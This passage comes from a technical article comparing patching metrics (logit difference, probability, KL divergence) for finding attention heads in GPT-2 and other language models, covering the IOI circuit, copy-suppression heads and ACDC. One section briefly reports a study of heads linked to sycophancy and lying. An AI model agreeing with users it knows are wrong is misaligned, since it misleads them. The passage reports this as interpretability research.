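In another version of the experiment, Zhang and Nanda corrupted "Mary" and the first "John" but not the second "John". For token replacement, they used two random names. They kept everything else the same, including the 500 prompts and the cut-off.

| Corruption | Metric | Positive heads | Negative heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
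| Token replacement | Probability | 9.9 | none |
| Token replacement | KL divergence | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | none |
| Gaussian noise | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Gaussian noise | Probability | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | none |
| Gaussian noise | KL divergence | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | none |

Logit difference now finds exactly the three name movers and the two negative name movers. Probability misses both negative name movers under either corruption, and with token replacement it also misses two of the three name movers.

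KL divergence also misses both negative heads. A floor can't explain this, because KL divergence has no upper limit and a harmful patch can always push the output further from the clean run. Zhang and Nanda offer no explanation. The name movers may have such large effects on KL divergence that they widen the cut-off too far for the negative heads to pass it. KL divergence did reveal negative heads when the second "John" changed, but this result shows that it doesn't do so reliably.

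None of the metrics finds the S-inhibition heads in this version. With token replacement and logit difference, the two versions of the experiment find nine heads in total, but only three (9.9, 10.7 and 11.10) appear in both. Changing which words were corrupted therefore changed the list more than switching between logit difference and probability did when the second "John" was corrupted.

Using the IOI circuit as the answer key favours logit difference. The other two tasks are a useful check because their circuits were found differently.

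### Later years and Python documentation

In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17". Any two-digit number above 45 is correct. Zhang and Nanda replaced the 45 with 01 in the corrupted prompts and averaged the effects over 300 prompts. Their probability metric is the total probability of all the later years. Their logit difference is the sum of the later years' logits minus the sum of the earlier years' logits.

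| Metric | Positive heads | Negative heads |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1, 10.4 | none |
| Probability | 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | none |
| KL divergence | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | 10.7 |

Probability, logit difference and KL divergence all find heads 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1. Earlier studies of this task, which used more sophisticated methods, had identified those three heads and 6.9. KL divergence and logit difference also find 6.9, but probability misses it. Logit difference also finds 10.4, which Zhang and Nanda don't list among the heads that the earlier work supports. That head could make a real contribution or be a false positive.

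Only KL divergence flags 10.7, the same head that works against the right answer in the IOI task. A plausible reason is that 10.7 lowers the logit of numbers the model is about to repeat, such as the "45" in the clean prompt. The logit difference compares numbers later than 45 with earlier ones, so it leaves out 45 itself. KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, so it would register the change. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

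Gaussian noise gives erratic results on this task. For example, head 6.1 is negative by logit difference but positive by probability and KL divergence. The definition of the logit difference may contribute to this. It subtracts the summed logits of the earlier years from those of the later years, and because the two groups differ in size, a shift shared by all years doesn't cancel. For 1745, there are 54 later years and 45 earlier ones, so a head that raises every year's logit by 1 raises the metric by 9. For 1780, there are 19 later years and 80 earlier ones, so the same head lowers the metric by 61.

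The docstring task uses a four-layer attention-only transformer. The prompt contains a Python function with several named arguments, followed by documentation that describes them in order. The model has to predict the next argument's name, and it is correct 56% of the time. Zhang and Nanda changed that argument's name in the function definition. They ran 200 examples and patched each head at one token position at a time, so the results also show where in the prompt a head matters.

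| Position patched | Logit difference | Probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument's name | 0.0, 0.1, 0.5 | none | none |
| Last token | 2.3, 3.0, 3.5, 3.6 | 3.0, 3.6 | 2.3, 3.0, 3.6 |

Every metric finds heads 3.0 and 3.6, which usually have the largest effects. Earlier work had identified them as the heads that move the argument's name to the output. Only logit difference flags heads in the first layer. Those heads process the name where it first appears, so they matter to a researcher tracing its whole route through the model.

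This sensitivity can also make results noisier. When Zhang and Nanda used Gaussian noise instead, logit difference flagged seven heads at the last token, one at the argument's name, two early heads at other positions and four negative heads. Probability still flagged only heads 3.0 and 3.6. They call the Gaussian noise results quite noisy for every metric except probability. On this task, probability gives a short list of heads that is likely right, and logit difference gives a longer list that needs more checking.

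In every token-replacement table, including the one that corrupts the other two names, logit difference and KL divergence both detect every head that probability detects, and they often detect heads that it misses. Probability was therefore the stricter metric when the corrupted prompts were well-formed.

The choice of metric also changed how MLP effects compared across token positions. In factual recall with GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

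### What negative heads do

A head that lowers the score of the right answer looks like a defect. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it improves the model's predictions overall. It corrects a tendency to repeat words, in three steps:

1. **Copying.** Earlier components predict a word that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they favour "love".
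2. **Attention.** Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. **Suppression.** The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

McDougall and colleagues checked this account by examining the head's weights. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. They also tested what the head attends to by giving it the vector for a predicted token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the head responded most strongly to the same token in the text.

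They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. At each position they kept its attention only to the words that the model was most strongly predicting, and kept only the part of its output that lowered those words' logits. They compared the result with a version of the model in which an average replaced the head's direct effect on the output. The share of the head's behaviour that copy suppression explains is

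$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{suppression only}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{head removed}}}$$

where $\overline{D}$ is the average KL divergence from the full model's predictions. The result was 76.9%.

This explains why 10.7 is harmful in the IOI task. The right answer, "Mary", already appears in the sentence, so a head that discourages repetition works against it. Copying is correct by design in this task but is often a mistake in ordinary text. McDougall and colleagues also found that removing the head's direct effect changes GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident. This fits the earlier speculation that negative heads limit the model's overconfidence, although the authors caution that the better calibration may be a side effect of suppressing copies.

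In the clean run, head 10.7 lowers the logit of "Mary" because the model is about to produce that name. In the corrupted run, it lowers the logit of "John" instead. Patching in its clean output therefore lowers the logit of "Mary" and stops the head from lowering the logit of "John". Both changes reduce the logit difference. The probability of "Mary" also falls, but only slightly, because it is already close to zero.

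The two negative name movers also interact. Once 10.7 has suppressed a name, the model predicts it less strongly, which leaves 11.10 with less to suppress. If 10.7 stops working, 11.10 partly compensates. The measured effect of 10.7 includes this compensation, so it can understate how much 10.7 writes.

Similarly, when the name movers stop working, the negative heads have less copying to suppress, so the logit of the correct name is higher than it would otherwise be. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation for the missing name movers to heads 10.7 and 11.10. Part of the resilience that Wang and colleagues observed therefore comes from reduced suppression by the negative heads rather than from backup heads.

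*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) provides evidence for the negative heads that doesn't depend on any patching metric. It introduces a method that classifies heads from their weights alone. In GPT-2 small, the method identifies all three name movers as heads that copy names and both negative name movers as heads that suppress them. Head 11.10, which the probability metric misses, is therefore a real component and not an artifact of the logit difference used to build the circuit.

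McDougall and colleagues warn that a method that finds only helpful components will not faithfully explain the model's behaviour. A circuit without the negative heads would favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does.

### Suppression can also help

Whether suppression counts as harmful depends on which word a head suppresses. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tested Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters on a task with a repeated name. It replaced each head's output with an average and measured how much this weakened the model's preference for the correct name over the repeated one. In each model, the head with the largest contribution attends to the second occurrence of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit.

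A head that lowers the logit of "John" has a positive effect by logit difference, because it widens the gap in favour of "Mary". The logit of "Mary" alone could miss this head entirely. Probability would detect it only to the extent that "John" had probability to lose.

Suppression also matters in a much larger model, Gemma 3-12B. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) selected five heads that seemed to suppress the original answer once the prompt contained a negation. Patching in their outputs from the prompt without the negation shifted the log-probability gap between the two answers by 21.4% after normalisation, compared with an average of 2.1% for random sets of heads from the same layers. The test used 1,540 prompt pairs that were not used to select the heads.

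The study also restored only the part of head 31.13's output that came from the answer tokens. This raised the log-probability of the original answer by 0.129 and lowered that of the alternative by 0.028. A metric that measured only the alternative answer's log-probability would have captured less than a fifth of the change in the gap between the two.

### Evidence since 2023

Later work has confirmed parts of the IOI result, but nobody seems to have repeated the full three-way comparison on a large model. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) reran the IOI test on GPT-2 small to demonstrate its software. It replaced each head's output at the last token of the clean run with that head's output from the corrupted run, holding the other heads' outputs fixed. By logit difference, heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 had the three strongest negative effects, and 10.7 and 11.10 had the two strongest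 positive ones. The signs are the reverse of those in the denoising tables because this patch removes a head's normal contribution.

The same study shows why a high rank doesn't prove that a head is necessary. When Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name movers with averages, the logit difference rose slightly, from 3.48 to 3.52. The other heads' outputs could change this time, so compensation is a likely reason.

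*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) patched in the opposite direction, from the clean run into the corrupted run, and again found that 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 restore the answer most, while 10.7 has a strongly negative effect. It calls 10.7 a "backup head", but a backup head would raise the score of the correct name, and 10.7 is a negative name mover in the original circuit.

A closer test of whether the metric changes the selection comes from Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and 32 maths word problems. In the clean run, the prompt contained a worked example that led the model to reason step by step. In the corrupted run, the example gave only an answer. They patched head outputs from the first run into the second and scored the patches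 in two ways:

- **Jensen-Shannon divergence** measures the distance between the patched and clean output distributions. It is a symmetric relative of KL divergence.
- **Margin recovery** is a normalised logit difference between the correct answer and whichever other token has the highest logit.

Each metric selected about 12 heads per problem, and the two selections shared 8.75 heads on average. Both metrics selected head 14.10 most often. When Dura and colleagues patched in random activations instead, the selections shared only 1.66 heads on average, so the overlap is not due only to some heads disturbing the output whatever is patched in.

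They then set the selected heads' outputs to zero while the model reasoned step by step. Accuracy fell from 65.6% to 0% for the heads selected by divergence and to 6.3% for those selected by margin. Zeroing randomly chosen heads lowered it to 37.5%. With 32 problems, the difference between 0% and 6.3% is two correct answers, too few to favour either metric. They also selected only the heads that best restored the clean behaviour, so the results can't show whether the two metrics agree about negative heads.

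The choice of metric can also change conclusions about kinds of heads. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) corrupted ordinary text and patched all 144 heads in GPT-2. They scored recovery by the model's average negative log-probability for the text and by the character-level difference between its generated output and the clean output. They also gave each head a copying score, based on how reliably its weights promote the token it reads.

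When Chan and colleagues shuffled some of the tokens, the copying score had a correlation of 0.60 with recovery in log-probability but only 0.34 with recovery in the generated text. When they substituted random tokens, the correlations were closer, at 0.74 and 0.66. After they controlled for each head's layer and the size of its weights, the correlation for random substitutions was higher with recovery in the generated text (0.78) than in log-probability (0.73). Copying heads stand out by either metric, but how much depends on the metric, the corruption and the controls.

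Other researchers have adopted logit difference without repeating the comparison. For example, *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) uses it to find heads in models that process images and text, and cites Zhang and Nanda's recommendation as the reason. The paper therefore adds no evidence on which heads patching with probability or KL divergence would have identified in those models.

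Two metrics that select different heads may still have found the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They varied how common the input tokens were and repeated each extraction three times. The circuits contained different connections, but connections found with one kind of input also worked for the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The study didn't vary the metric, but two metrics can likewise produce different lists of heads because the model has several routes to the same result and each search happened to keep a different one.

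## When does logit difference mislead?

Logit difference became the usual recommendation mainly because it cancels anything that raises both answers' logits equally, such as a head that boosts every name. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several metrics, and say they trust logit difference most when the metrics disagree. Later studies follow such advice. For example, *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* adopts the metric because Zhang and Nanda recommend it. The paper tests models on questions such as whether one object in an image is to the left or right of another. In the corrupted run, the two objects swap places.

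Logit difference uses only two of the model's output logits, and the subtraction hides which of them changed. Both properties can lead to wrong conclusions about a head.

### Damage that looks like recovery

Suppose "Mary" leads "John" by 6 logits in the clean run. In the corrupted run, "Mary" has a logit of 2 and "John" has a logit of 8, while 50,000 other tokens have a logit of −2.8 each. Three different patches could each move the logit difference from −6 to −3, which is a normalised effect of 0.25:

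| Patch | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Probability of "Mary" | Probability of either name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8 | 0.12% | 50% |
| Copies "Mary" | 5 | 8 | 2.4% | 51% |
| Suppresses "John" | 2 | 5 | 0.23% | 5% |
| Halves every logit | 1 | 4 | 0.02% | 0.5% |

Halving every logit brings the output closer to uniform. This adds no information about who gives the book and makes "Mary" less likely, yet it scores as high on logit difference as copying the right name does.

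Denoising is prone to this error because it starts from the corrupted run. "John" is the right answer to the corrupted prompt, so the model strongly favours it, and anything that weakens the model's preferences narrows the gap. If a patch multiplies every logit by a factor $c$ between 0 and 1, the normalised effect is

$$\hat{E} = (1-c)\,\frac{-d_{\text{corr}}}{d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{corr}}}$$

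where $d_{\text{clean}}$ and $d_{\text{corr}}$ are the logit differences in the clean and corrupted runs. When the two prompts mirror each other, so that $d_{\text{corr}} = -d_{\text{clean}}$, this equals $(1-c)/2$. Even a patch that erased all the model's preferences would score 0.5, and uniform shrinkage can't score higher. It therefore can't explain the 1.04 that Zhang and Nanda obtained by restoring the S-inhibition heads. However, single heads usually score well below 0.5, so for them the limit offers no protection.

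The formula gives zero if the corrupted model assigns equal logits to the two names. Gaussian noise comes closer to this condition than token replacement. Zhang and Nanda found that the name movers gave "Mary" 0.58 of their attention in the clean run, but under noise they gave 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to the first "John". This error should therefore be smaller under noise, although noise disrupts some heads in other ways.

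When patching in the opposite direction (noising), a drop in logit difference doesn't show whether the patch caused damage or removed a useful head's contribution, because both shrink the clean run's positive logit difference.

Heimersheim and Nanda list probability and log-probability as free of this kind of false positive. That is true in the table, where the probability that "John" loses goes to other tokens. But if "Mary" and "John" were the only possible answers, halving both logits would raise the probability of "Mary" from 0.2% to 4.7%. Probability is therefore a weak safeguard in a forced choice, where the model may put nearly all its probability on two words.

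It is better to look at each answer separately, as Heimersheim and Nanda also recommend. For a whole sweep, a researcher can plot the change in the "Mary" logit against the change in the "John" logit, with one point per head. Copying raises the "Mary" logit, suppression lowers the "John" logit, and damage tends to lower both. The researcher should centre the logits first, because otherwise a head that lowers every logit equally would look like damage.

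*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024) uses the same idea for steering, which changes a model's behaviour by modifying its activations. It scores desired and undesired continuations separately to show whether an intervention promotes the desired ones or demotes the undesired ones.

Some components help by lowering the logits of wrong answers, so a logit difference that grows because a wrong answer's logit falls isn't always misleading. For this reason, *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures the change in the correct option's logit relative to the change in the average logit of all four options. It also checks whether the patch makes the correct option's logit the highest of the four.

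Separate logits may not distinguish a suppression head from a patch that happens to disturb "John" more than "Mary". A control group can help. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) studies heads that it links to both sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and lying. It set these heads to zero and recorded the shift in logit difference, then did the same with random heads whose output matrices had the same norm:

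| Model | Selected heads | Random heads of matched norm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +3.91 | +0.61 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.45 | +0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.64 | −0.01 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +8.47 | +2.98 |
| Phi-4 | +0.99 | −0.56 |

The selected heads had a larger effect than the random heads in every model, but the margin varied. In Mistral-7B, the random heads produced about two-thirds of the shift that the selected heads did, so most of the selected heads' effect could come from disturbing the model with heads of that size. In Qwen3-8B, the random heads produced almost no shift.

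These experiments replaced activations with zeros, which are often far from anything the model normally computes. Patching one head from a nearly identical prompt should disrupt the model less, but the risk grows when researchers patch many heads together or take activations from a very different prompt.

### Answers outside the pair

Logit difference also doesn't measure how much total probability the model gives the two names. In the table of patches, the patch that halves every logit leaves the names with a combined probability of only 0.5%, but the logit difference would be the same if they still shared half the probability.

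Logit difference compares only two answers, so it can overstate or miss the effect of a patch that raises the logit of a third. Suppose a patch changes the logits of "Mary" and "John" from 2 and 8 to 5 each, but raises "the" to 12. The logit difference moves from −6 to 0, a normalised effect of 0.5, although the model now answers "the". If another patch raises "the" to 12 without changing the logit of either name, the measured effect is zero, even though the model's answer has changed.

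Logit difference can mislead on the IOI task because GPT-2 small gives roughly half its probability to tokens other than the two names, even in the clean run. Researchers can reduce this risk through prompt design. *Projective Steering* instructs the model to answer with one of two words, such as "left" or "right". It uses "front" and "back" for depth because the models' tokenizers split "in front of" and "behind" into several tokens. It also keeps only the image pairs for which the model answers correctly in both unpatched runs.

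*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), a study of how models decide to cite a source, similarly restricts its analysis to examples where the clean and corrupted runs have clear, opposite top tokens. Both filters ensure that the chosen pair describes the two unpatched runs well, but it may not describe the output after a patch.

Adding more comparison answers helps only partly. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studies how models put their confidence into words, using ten confidence classes. Its logit difference is the logit of the class the model originally chose minus the mean logit of the other nine. Suppose the chosen class has a logit of 10 and the others have 7 each, which gives a difference of 3. If a patch raises one of the others to 11.5, the mean rises by only 0.5. The difference is still 2.5, even though a different class now has the highest logit. The study also reports how often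 the most likely token changes, which would reveal the switch.

For a two-answer task, the simplest check is to report $q$, the combined probability of the two names, alongside the logit difference. If the logit difference recovers while $q$ falls sharply, the patch has moved the model away from both answers. A genuine suppression head can also lower $q$, as it does in the table, so a drop in $q$ is a reason to inspect the most likely tokens rather than to discard the head.

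### The comparison answer defines the question

Subtracting the logit of "John" from that of "Mary" changes the question from why the model predicts "Mary" to why it predicts "Mary" rather than "John". Using a different comparison answer changes the question again. The table below shows the effects of four hypothetical patches on three logit differences. "Alice" is a name that doesn't occur in the prompt.

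| Effect of patching the head | "Mary" − "John" | "Mary" − "Alice" | "Mary" − "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises "Mary" by 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Lowers "John" by 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Raises both names in the prompt by 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Raises all names by 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

With "John" as the comparison answer, logit difference detects heads that distinguish the two people in the sentence. These include heads that suppress the repeated name, but the effects of heads that copy both names equally cancel out. With "Alice", the metric detects heads that copy from the prompt, whether or not they choose the right name, but it misses heads that only lower "John". With "the", it also detects heads that prepare the model to produce a name rather than another kind of word.

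The prompts must match the question too. "John gave a book to" and "Mary gave a book to" are both likely to be followed by a name, so patching between them won't reveal a head that raises the logits of all names, even if the metric compares a name with "the". A corrupted prompt that is likely to be followed by a different kind of word could reveal it.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* measures the logit difference between the left square bracket that opens a citation and the full stop that would end the sentence without one. Its clean prompts contain relevant material and its corrupted prompts contain distractors. This comparison identifies components that influence whether the model starts a citation. Finding the components that influence which of two sources the model cites would require comparing the tokens that identify those sources, probably at a later position in the text.

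A fixed comparison can also make it hard to separate an answer's content from a preference for a particular word. If "left" were always the clean answer, a high-scoring head might raise the logit of "left" for reasons unrelated to the objects' positions. *Projective Steering* uses each image once in the clean run and once in the corrupted run, so that each word is the clean answer equally often. It also reverses the order of the objects in the question.

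Changing the comparison answer requires no new patched runs. The model already produces a logit for every token, so a researcher who saves them can compute all three differences in the table from one sweep. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest storing results in a large table with a row for each patching experiment and a column for each metric. A head that scores highly against "John" but not against "Alice" probably works by suppressing "John". A head that scores highly only against "the" probably contributes more to predicting that a name comes next than to choosing which name.

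### Rescaling by layer normalisation

A patch can also move the logit difference by changing $s$, the standard deviation by which layer normalisation divides the residual stream.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derived the size of this effect for a single logit. For a gap between two logits, the same derivation gives

$$\Delta d = \left(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\right) d \;+\; \frac{s}{s'}\, w$$

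where $d$ is the logit difference before the patch, $s'$ is the new standard deviation, and $w$ is the change that the patch would cause at the old scale. The formula leaves out the logits' constant terms. The first part is pure rescaling and depends on everything already in the residual stream. With $s/s' = 1.02$ and a gap of 10 logits, it adds 0.2 even if $w$ is zero.

Removing a head often reduces the standard deviation $s$, because the head's output tends to point in the same general direction as the rest of the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda tested this on one head in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where the head most increased the correct token's logit. $s$ fell on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, on 99% when they used an average output, and on 100% when they used zeros.

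Setting a last-layer head to zero can shrink the residual stream by about 5%. If the logit difference is 3.5, the shrinkage alone adds about 0.18 to it. A head that wrote 0.5 in favour of "Mary" would then appear to contribute only 0.34. A head that wrote 0.1 would appear harmful, because removing it would increase the logit difference by about 0.08. Rushing and Nanda observed a similar reversal for single logits, where zeroing a head that supported the correct token sometimes raised that token's logit.

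In denoising, the logit difference starts below zero, so a patch that increases $s$ moves it towards zero, which looks like recovery. A patch that decreases $s$ increases the model's preference for "John" and can make a neutral head look like a negative one. For mirrored prompts, a 2% change in scale produces a normalised effect of about 0.01. That is unlikely to put a head at the top of a ranking, but it could matter for heads near the cut-off.

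In Rushing and Nanda's experiments, rescaling offset around 30% of a head's direct contribution, averaged across many layers. They treat this figure as rough because it depends on selecting tokens where the head is active and capping extreme values. It also describes the effect on the correct token's logit, and the offset is probably smaller for the difference between two names' logits.

Rushing and Nanda suggest either not replacing activations with zeros or freezing layer normalisation during the intervention. To freeze it, a researcher reuses the standard deviation from the unpatched run in the patched run. Comparing the frozen and ordinary results shows how much of an effect comes from rescaling. The frozen result shouldn't replace the ordinary one, because some components, such as the confidence neurons in GPT-2 medium, affect the output by changing the normalisation scale.

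Another option is to repeat the sweep on the GPT-2 models that Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned to work without layer normalisation. But they caution that these models' internals are similar but not identical to the originals', so a head that behaves differently there may have changed during fine-tuning.

### Has anyone overturned a published result?

Nobody seems to have overturned a published head-patching result by showing that logit difference was misleading. The closest case involves patching a single direction within a model's internal state. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) re-examined distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it changes the answer as desired. In an earlier study of sentiment, one such direction scored 109.8% on a logit-difference metric, while patching the whole state scored exactly 100%.

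An effect above 100% doesn't show that the direction isolates sentiment more cleanly than the full state does. Tanyel and Ayvaz proved that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore exceed 100% only if the rest has the opposite effect. Training that rewards larger effects will favour parts whose effects exceed 100%.

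On a sentiment task, directions trained for the largest possible effect at the last state before the output moved Qwen2.5-0.5B's answer three times as far as patching the whole state did. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, training the directions to match the effect of patching the whole state.

An earlier paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), also used logit difference to score one-dimensional patches on the IOI task. Tanyel and Ayvaz report that it attributes one case of excess to a normally dormant pathway, an explanation that other researchers dispute.

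The logit differences in the sentiment study were correct, but the assumption that a larger effect means a better explanation was false. Counting how often the patched model prefers the desired answer could even have hidden the problem, because that count stops increasing once the preference has switched.

Patching a whole head involves no training, so a training objective can't introduce this bias. But the outputs of heads in the same layer also add up, and some heads counteract others. In *Projective Steering*, the strongest head in Gemma3-4B had a recovery score of 1.0, while the most negative head scored −0.28. A researcher who finds a head with a very high score can patch all the heads in its layer together for comparison. If the single head restores more than the whole layer does, other heads are probably counteracting it.

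## What do KL divergence and accuracy show that logit difference does not?

Unlike logit difference, KL divergence shows whether the rest of the output still matches the clean run. Accuracy shows on how many prompts the model's answer changed, which an average logit difference does not. However, both KL divergence and accuracy give little or no weight to heads that make small contributions.

### Why automated searches use KL divergence

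If $p$ is the clean run's output distribution and $q$ the patched run's, the formula for KL divergence becomes

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p_t \log \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

KL divergence is zero when the circuit's output distribution is identical to the full model's and positive otherwise, so a circuit can't score better than the full model it is supposed to explain.

Logit difference has no upper limit. If a search treats a larger logit difference as better, removing a negative head always counts as an improvement, and the resulting circuit can score higher than the full model because it leaves out part of the mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem for judging circuits. KL divergence addresses it by penalising both overconfident and underconfident circuits.

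A search could also aim to match the full model's logit difference instead of maximising it. Conmy and colleagues found this unstable in their automated search, ACDC. In one run of an early version, the logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, while the IOI circuit's was 3.55. When the remaining network overshoots the target, ACDC discards components that it would keep if the network were below the target, so the result depends on the order in which it tests the connections.

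Conmy and colleagues compared KL divergence with each task's own metric, which was logit difference for the IOI and documentation tasks and probability difference for the later-years task. They used ACDC and two other search methods, Subnetwork Probing and HISP. Subnetwork Probing learns which components to keep by gradient descent, and HISP ranks components by a gradient-based estimate of their importance. The scores below measure how well each method separated the connections in the published circuit from the rest, where 1 means perfect separation.

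| Task | ACDC: KL / task metric | Subnetwork Probing: KL / task metric | HISP: KL / task metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 / 0.589 | 0.823 / 0.707 | 0.789 / 0.836 |
| Later years | 0.853 / 0.461 | 0.806 / 0.812 | 0.693 / 0.706 |
| Python documentation | 0.982 / 0.972 | 0.937 / 0.942 | 0.805 / 0.821 |

KL divergence gave ACDC a large advantage on two of the three tasks. The IOI result is notable because Wang and colleagues had used logit difference to find the reference circuit. But with HISP, the task metric did slightly better on all three tasks. The benefit of KL divergence therefore depends on how a search uses the metric, and these results don't show that KL divergence is better for ranking heads in an ordinary sweep.

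ACDC recovered none of the negative heads on the IOI task when it used logit difference. With KL divergence, it recovered them only at very small thresholds, which also let many other connections into the circuit.

### What a KL score mixes together

KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, so it also measures changes unrelated to the task. In noising, it doesn't show the sign of the effect, because any departure from the clean output gives a positive score, whether the patch removed a helpful head's contribution or a harmful one's.

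Suppose the clean run gives "Mary" a probability of 49%, "John" 1.4%, and "the" and "them" 20% each. Four patches would score as follows:

| Effect of the patch on the logits | Change in logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers "Mary" by 1 | −1 | 0.119 |
| Raises "Mary" by 1 | +1 | 0.121 |
| Raises "John" by 1 | −1 | 0.010 |
| Raises "the" by 1 and lowers "them" by 1 | 0 | 0.197 |

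The first two patches have opposite effects on the task but almost the same KL divergence. The last patch has the highest KL divergence, even though it doesn't affect the choice between the names. Raising "John" reduces the logit difference as much as lowering "Mary" does, but its KL divergence is about a twelfth as large, because the clean run gives "John" so little probability. A noising sweep by KL divergence could therefore rank a head that suppresses "John" far below one that promotes "Mary".

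In denoising, the KL score can be positive or negative, because a patch can move the corrupted run's output closer to the clean output or further away. The score measures the match across the whole distribution, so its sign can differ from that of the change in logit difference.

These problems don't always change which heads stand out. *Weight Patching* (2026) located components in Llama-3.1-8B on a task about capital cities, using KL divergence and the similarity of an internal vector to a reference vector. Heatmaps of the two sets of scores highlighted the same heads. Heatmaps mostly show the strongest effects, though, so this is little evidence that the metrics also agree on weak or negative heads.

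KL divergence also depends on the order of its arguments. $D(p\,\|\,q)$ weights each token by its clean probability, so it heavily penalises a patch that makes a likely token unlikely. Jensen-Shannon divergence, which Dura and colleagues used in their patching study, treats the two distributions alike by comparing each with their average, $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(q\,\|\,m)$$

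Jensen-Shannon divergence can't exceed $\ln 2$ (about 0.693) with natural logarithms, so a single prompt can't dominate an average as it can with KL divergence, which has no upper limit. However, once the two distributions have little in common, Jensen-Shannon divergence changes little as they move further apart.

### Why small contributions almost vanish

Near the clean output, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. To see why, suppose a patch changes the logit of each token $t$ by $\Delta_t$. The patched probabilities are then proportional to $p_t e^{\Delta_t}$, and substituting them into the definition gives

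$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \log \sum_t p_t e^{\Delta_t} - \sum_t p_t \Delta_t$$

Expanding the exponential and the logarithm for small changes gives a first-order term that cancels the second sum exactly. What remains is

$$D(p\,\|\,q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sum_t p_t \Delta_t^2 - \Big(\sum_t p_t \Delta_t\Big)^2\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the clean probabilities. Halving every change therefore divides the KL divergence by about four.

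If the model has two equally likely answers and a patch shifts the logit difference by $\delta$, the approximation becomes $\delta^2/8$. The exact KL divergence is 0.120 for a shift of 1 and 0.00125 for a shift of 0.1, so a shift one tenth as large gives a KL divergence 96 times smaller.

Adding up the KL divergences from removing single heads understates their joint effect most when many heads each contribute a little. If ten heads each add 0.1 to the logit difference, removing all ten shifts it by 1 and gives a KL divergence of 0.120. Removing them one at a time gives ten KL divergences of 0.00125, which sum to 0.0125, about a tenth of the joint effect.

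KL divergence also depends on the model's confidence. If the clean run gives one of two answers a probability of 97%, shifting the logit difference by 1 against that answer gives a KL divergence of 0.020, and shifting it by 1 in the answer's favour gives 0.011. Removing a negative head causes the second kind of shift. KL divergence therefore penalises removing a negative head only lightly when the model is confident, which may be one reason ACDC needed such small thresholds to keep these heads.

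The square law applies to noising because the patched run starts at the clean output, where the slope of the KL divergence is zero. Denoising starts from the corrupted run, which is usually far from the clean output. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run and −3.5 in the corrupted run. A patch that adds 1 to the logit difference reduces the KL divergence by 0.92, and one that adds 0.1 reduces it by 0.094. The reduction is nearly proportional to the change in logit difference, even for small contributors. This may help explain why Zhang and Nanda's denoising sweeps found most of the same positive heads with KL divergence as with logit difference.

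ACDC moves between these two situations during a single search. It starts from the full model, where small effects add almost nothing to the KL divergence. Suppose earlier removals have shifted the logit difference between two equally likely answers by 1. Another shift of 0.1 in the same direction then raises the KL divergence by 0.024, about 19 times as much as it would have at the start. A shift of 0.1 in the opposite direction lowers it by 0.022, so the algorithm would readily remove that connection even if it is part of the mechanism. Two removals can therefore compensate for each other, even though no circuit can score better than the full model on KL divergence.

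### When rounding errors swamp the score

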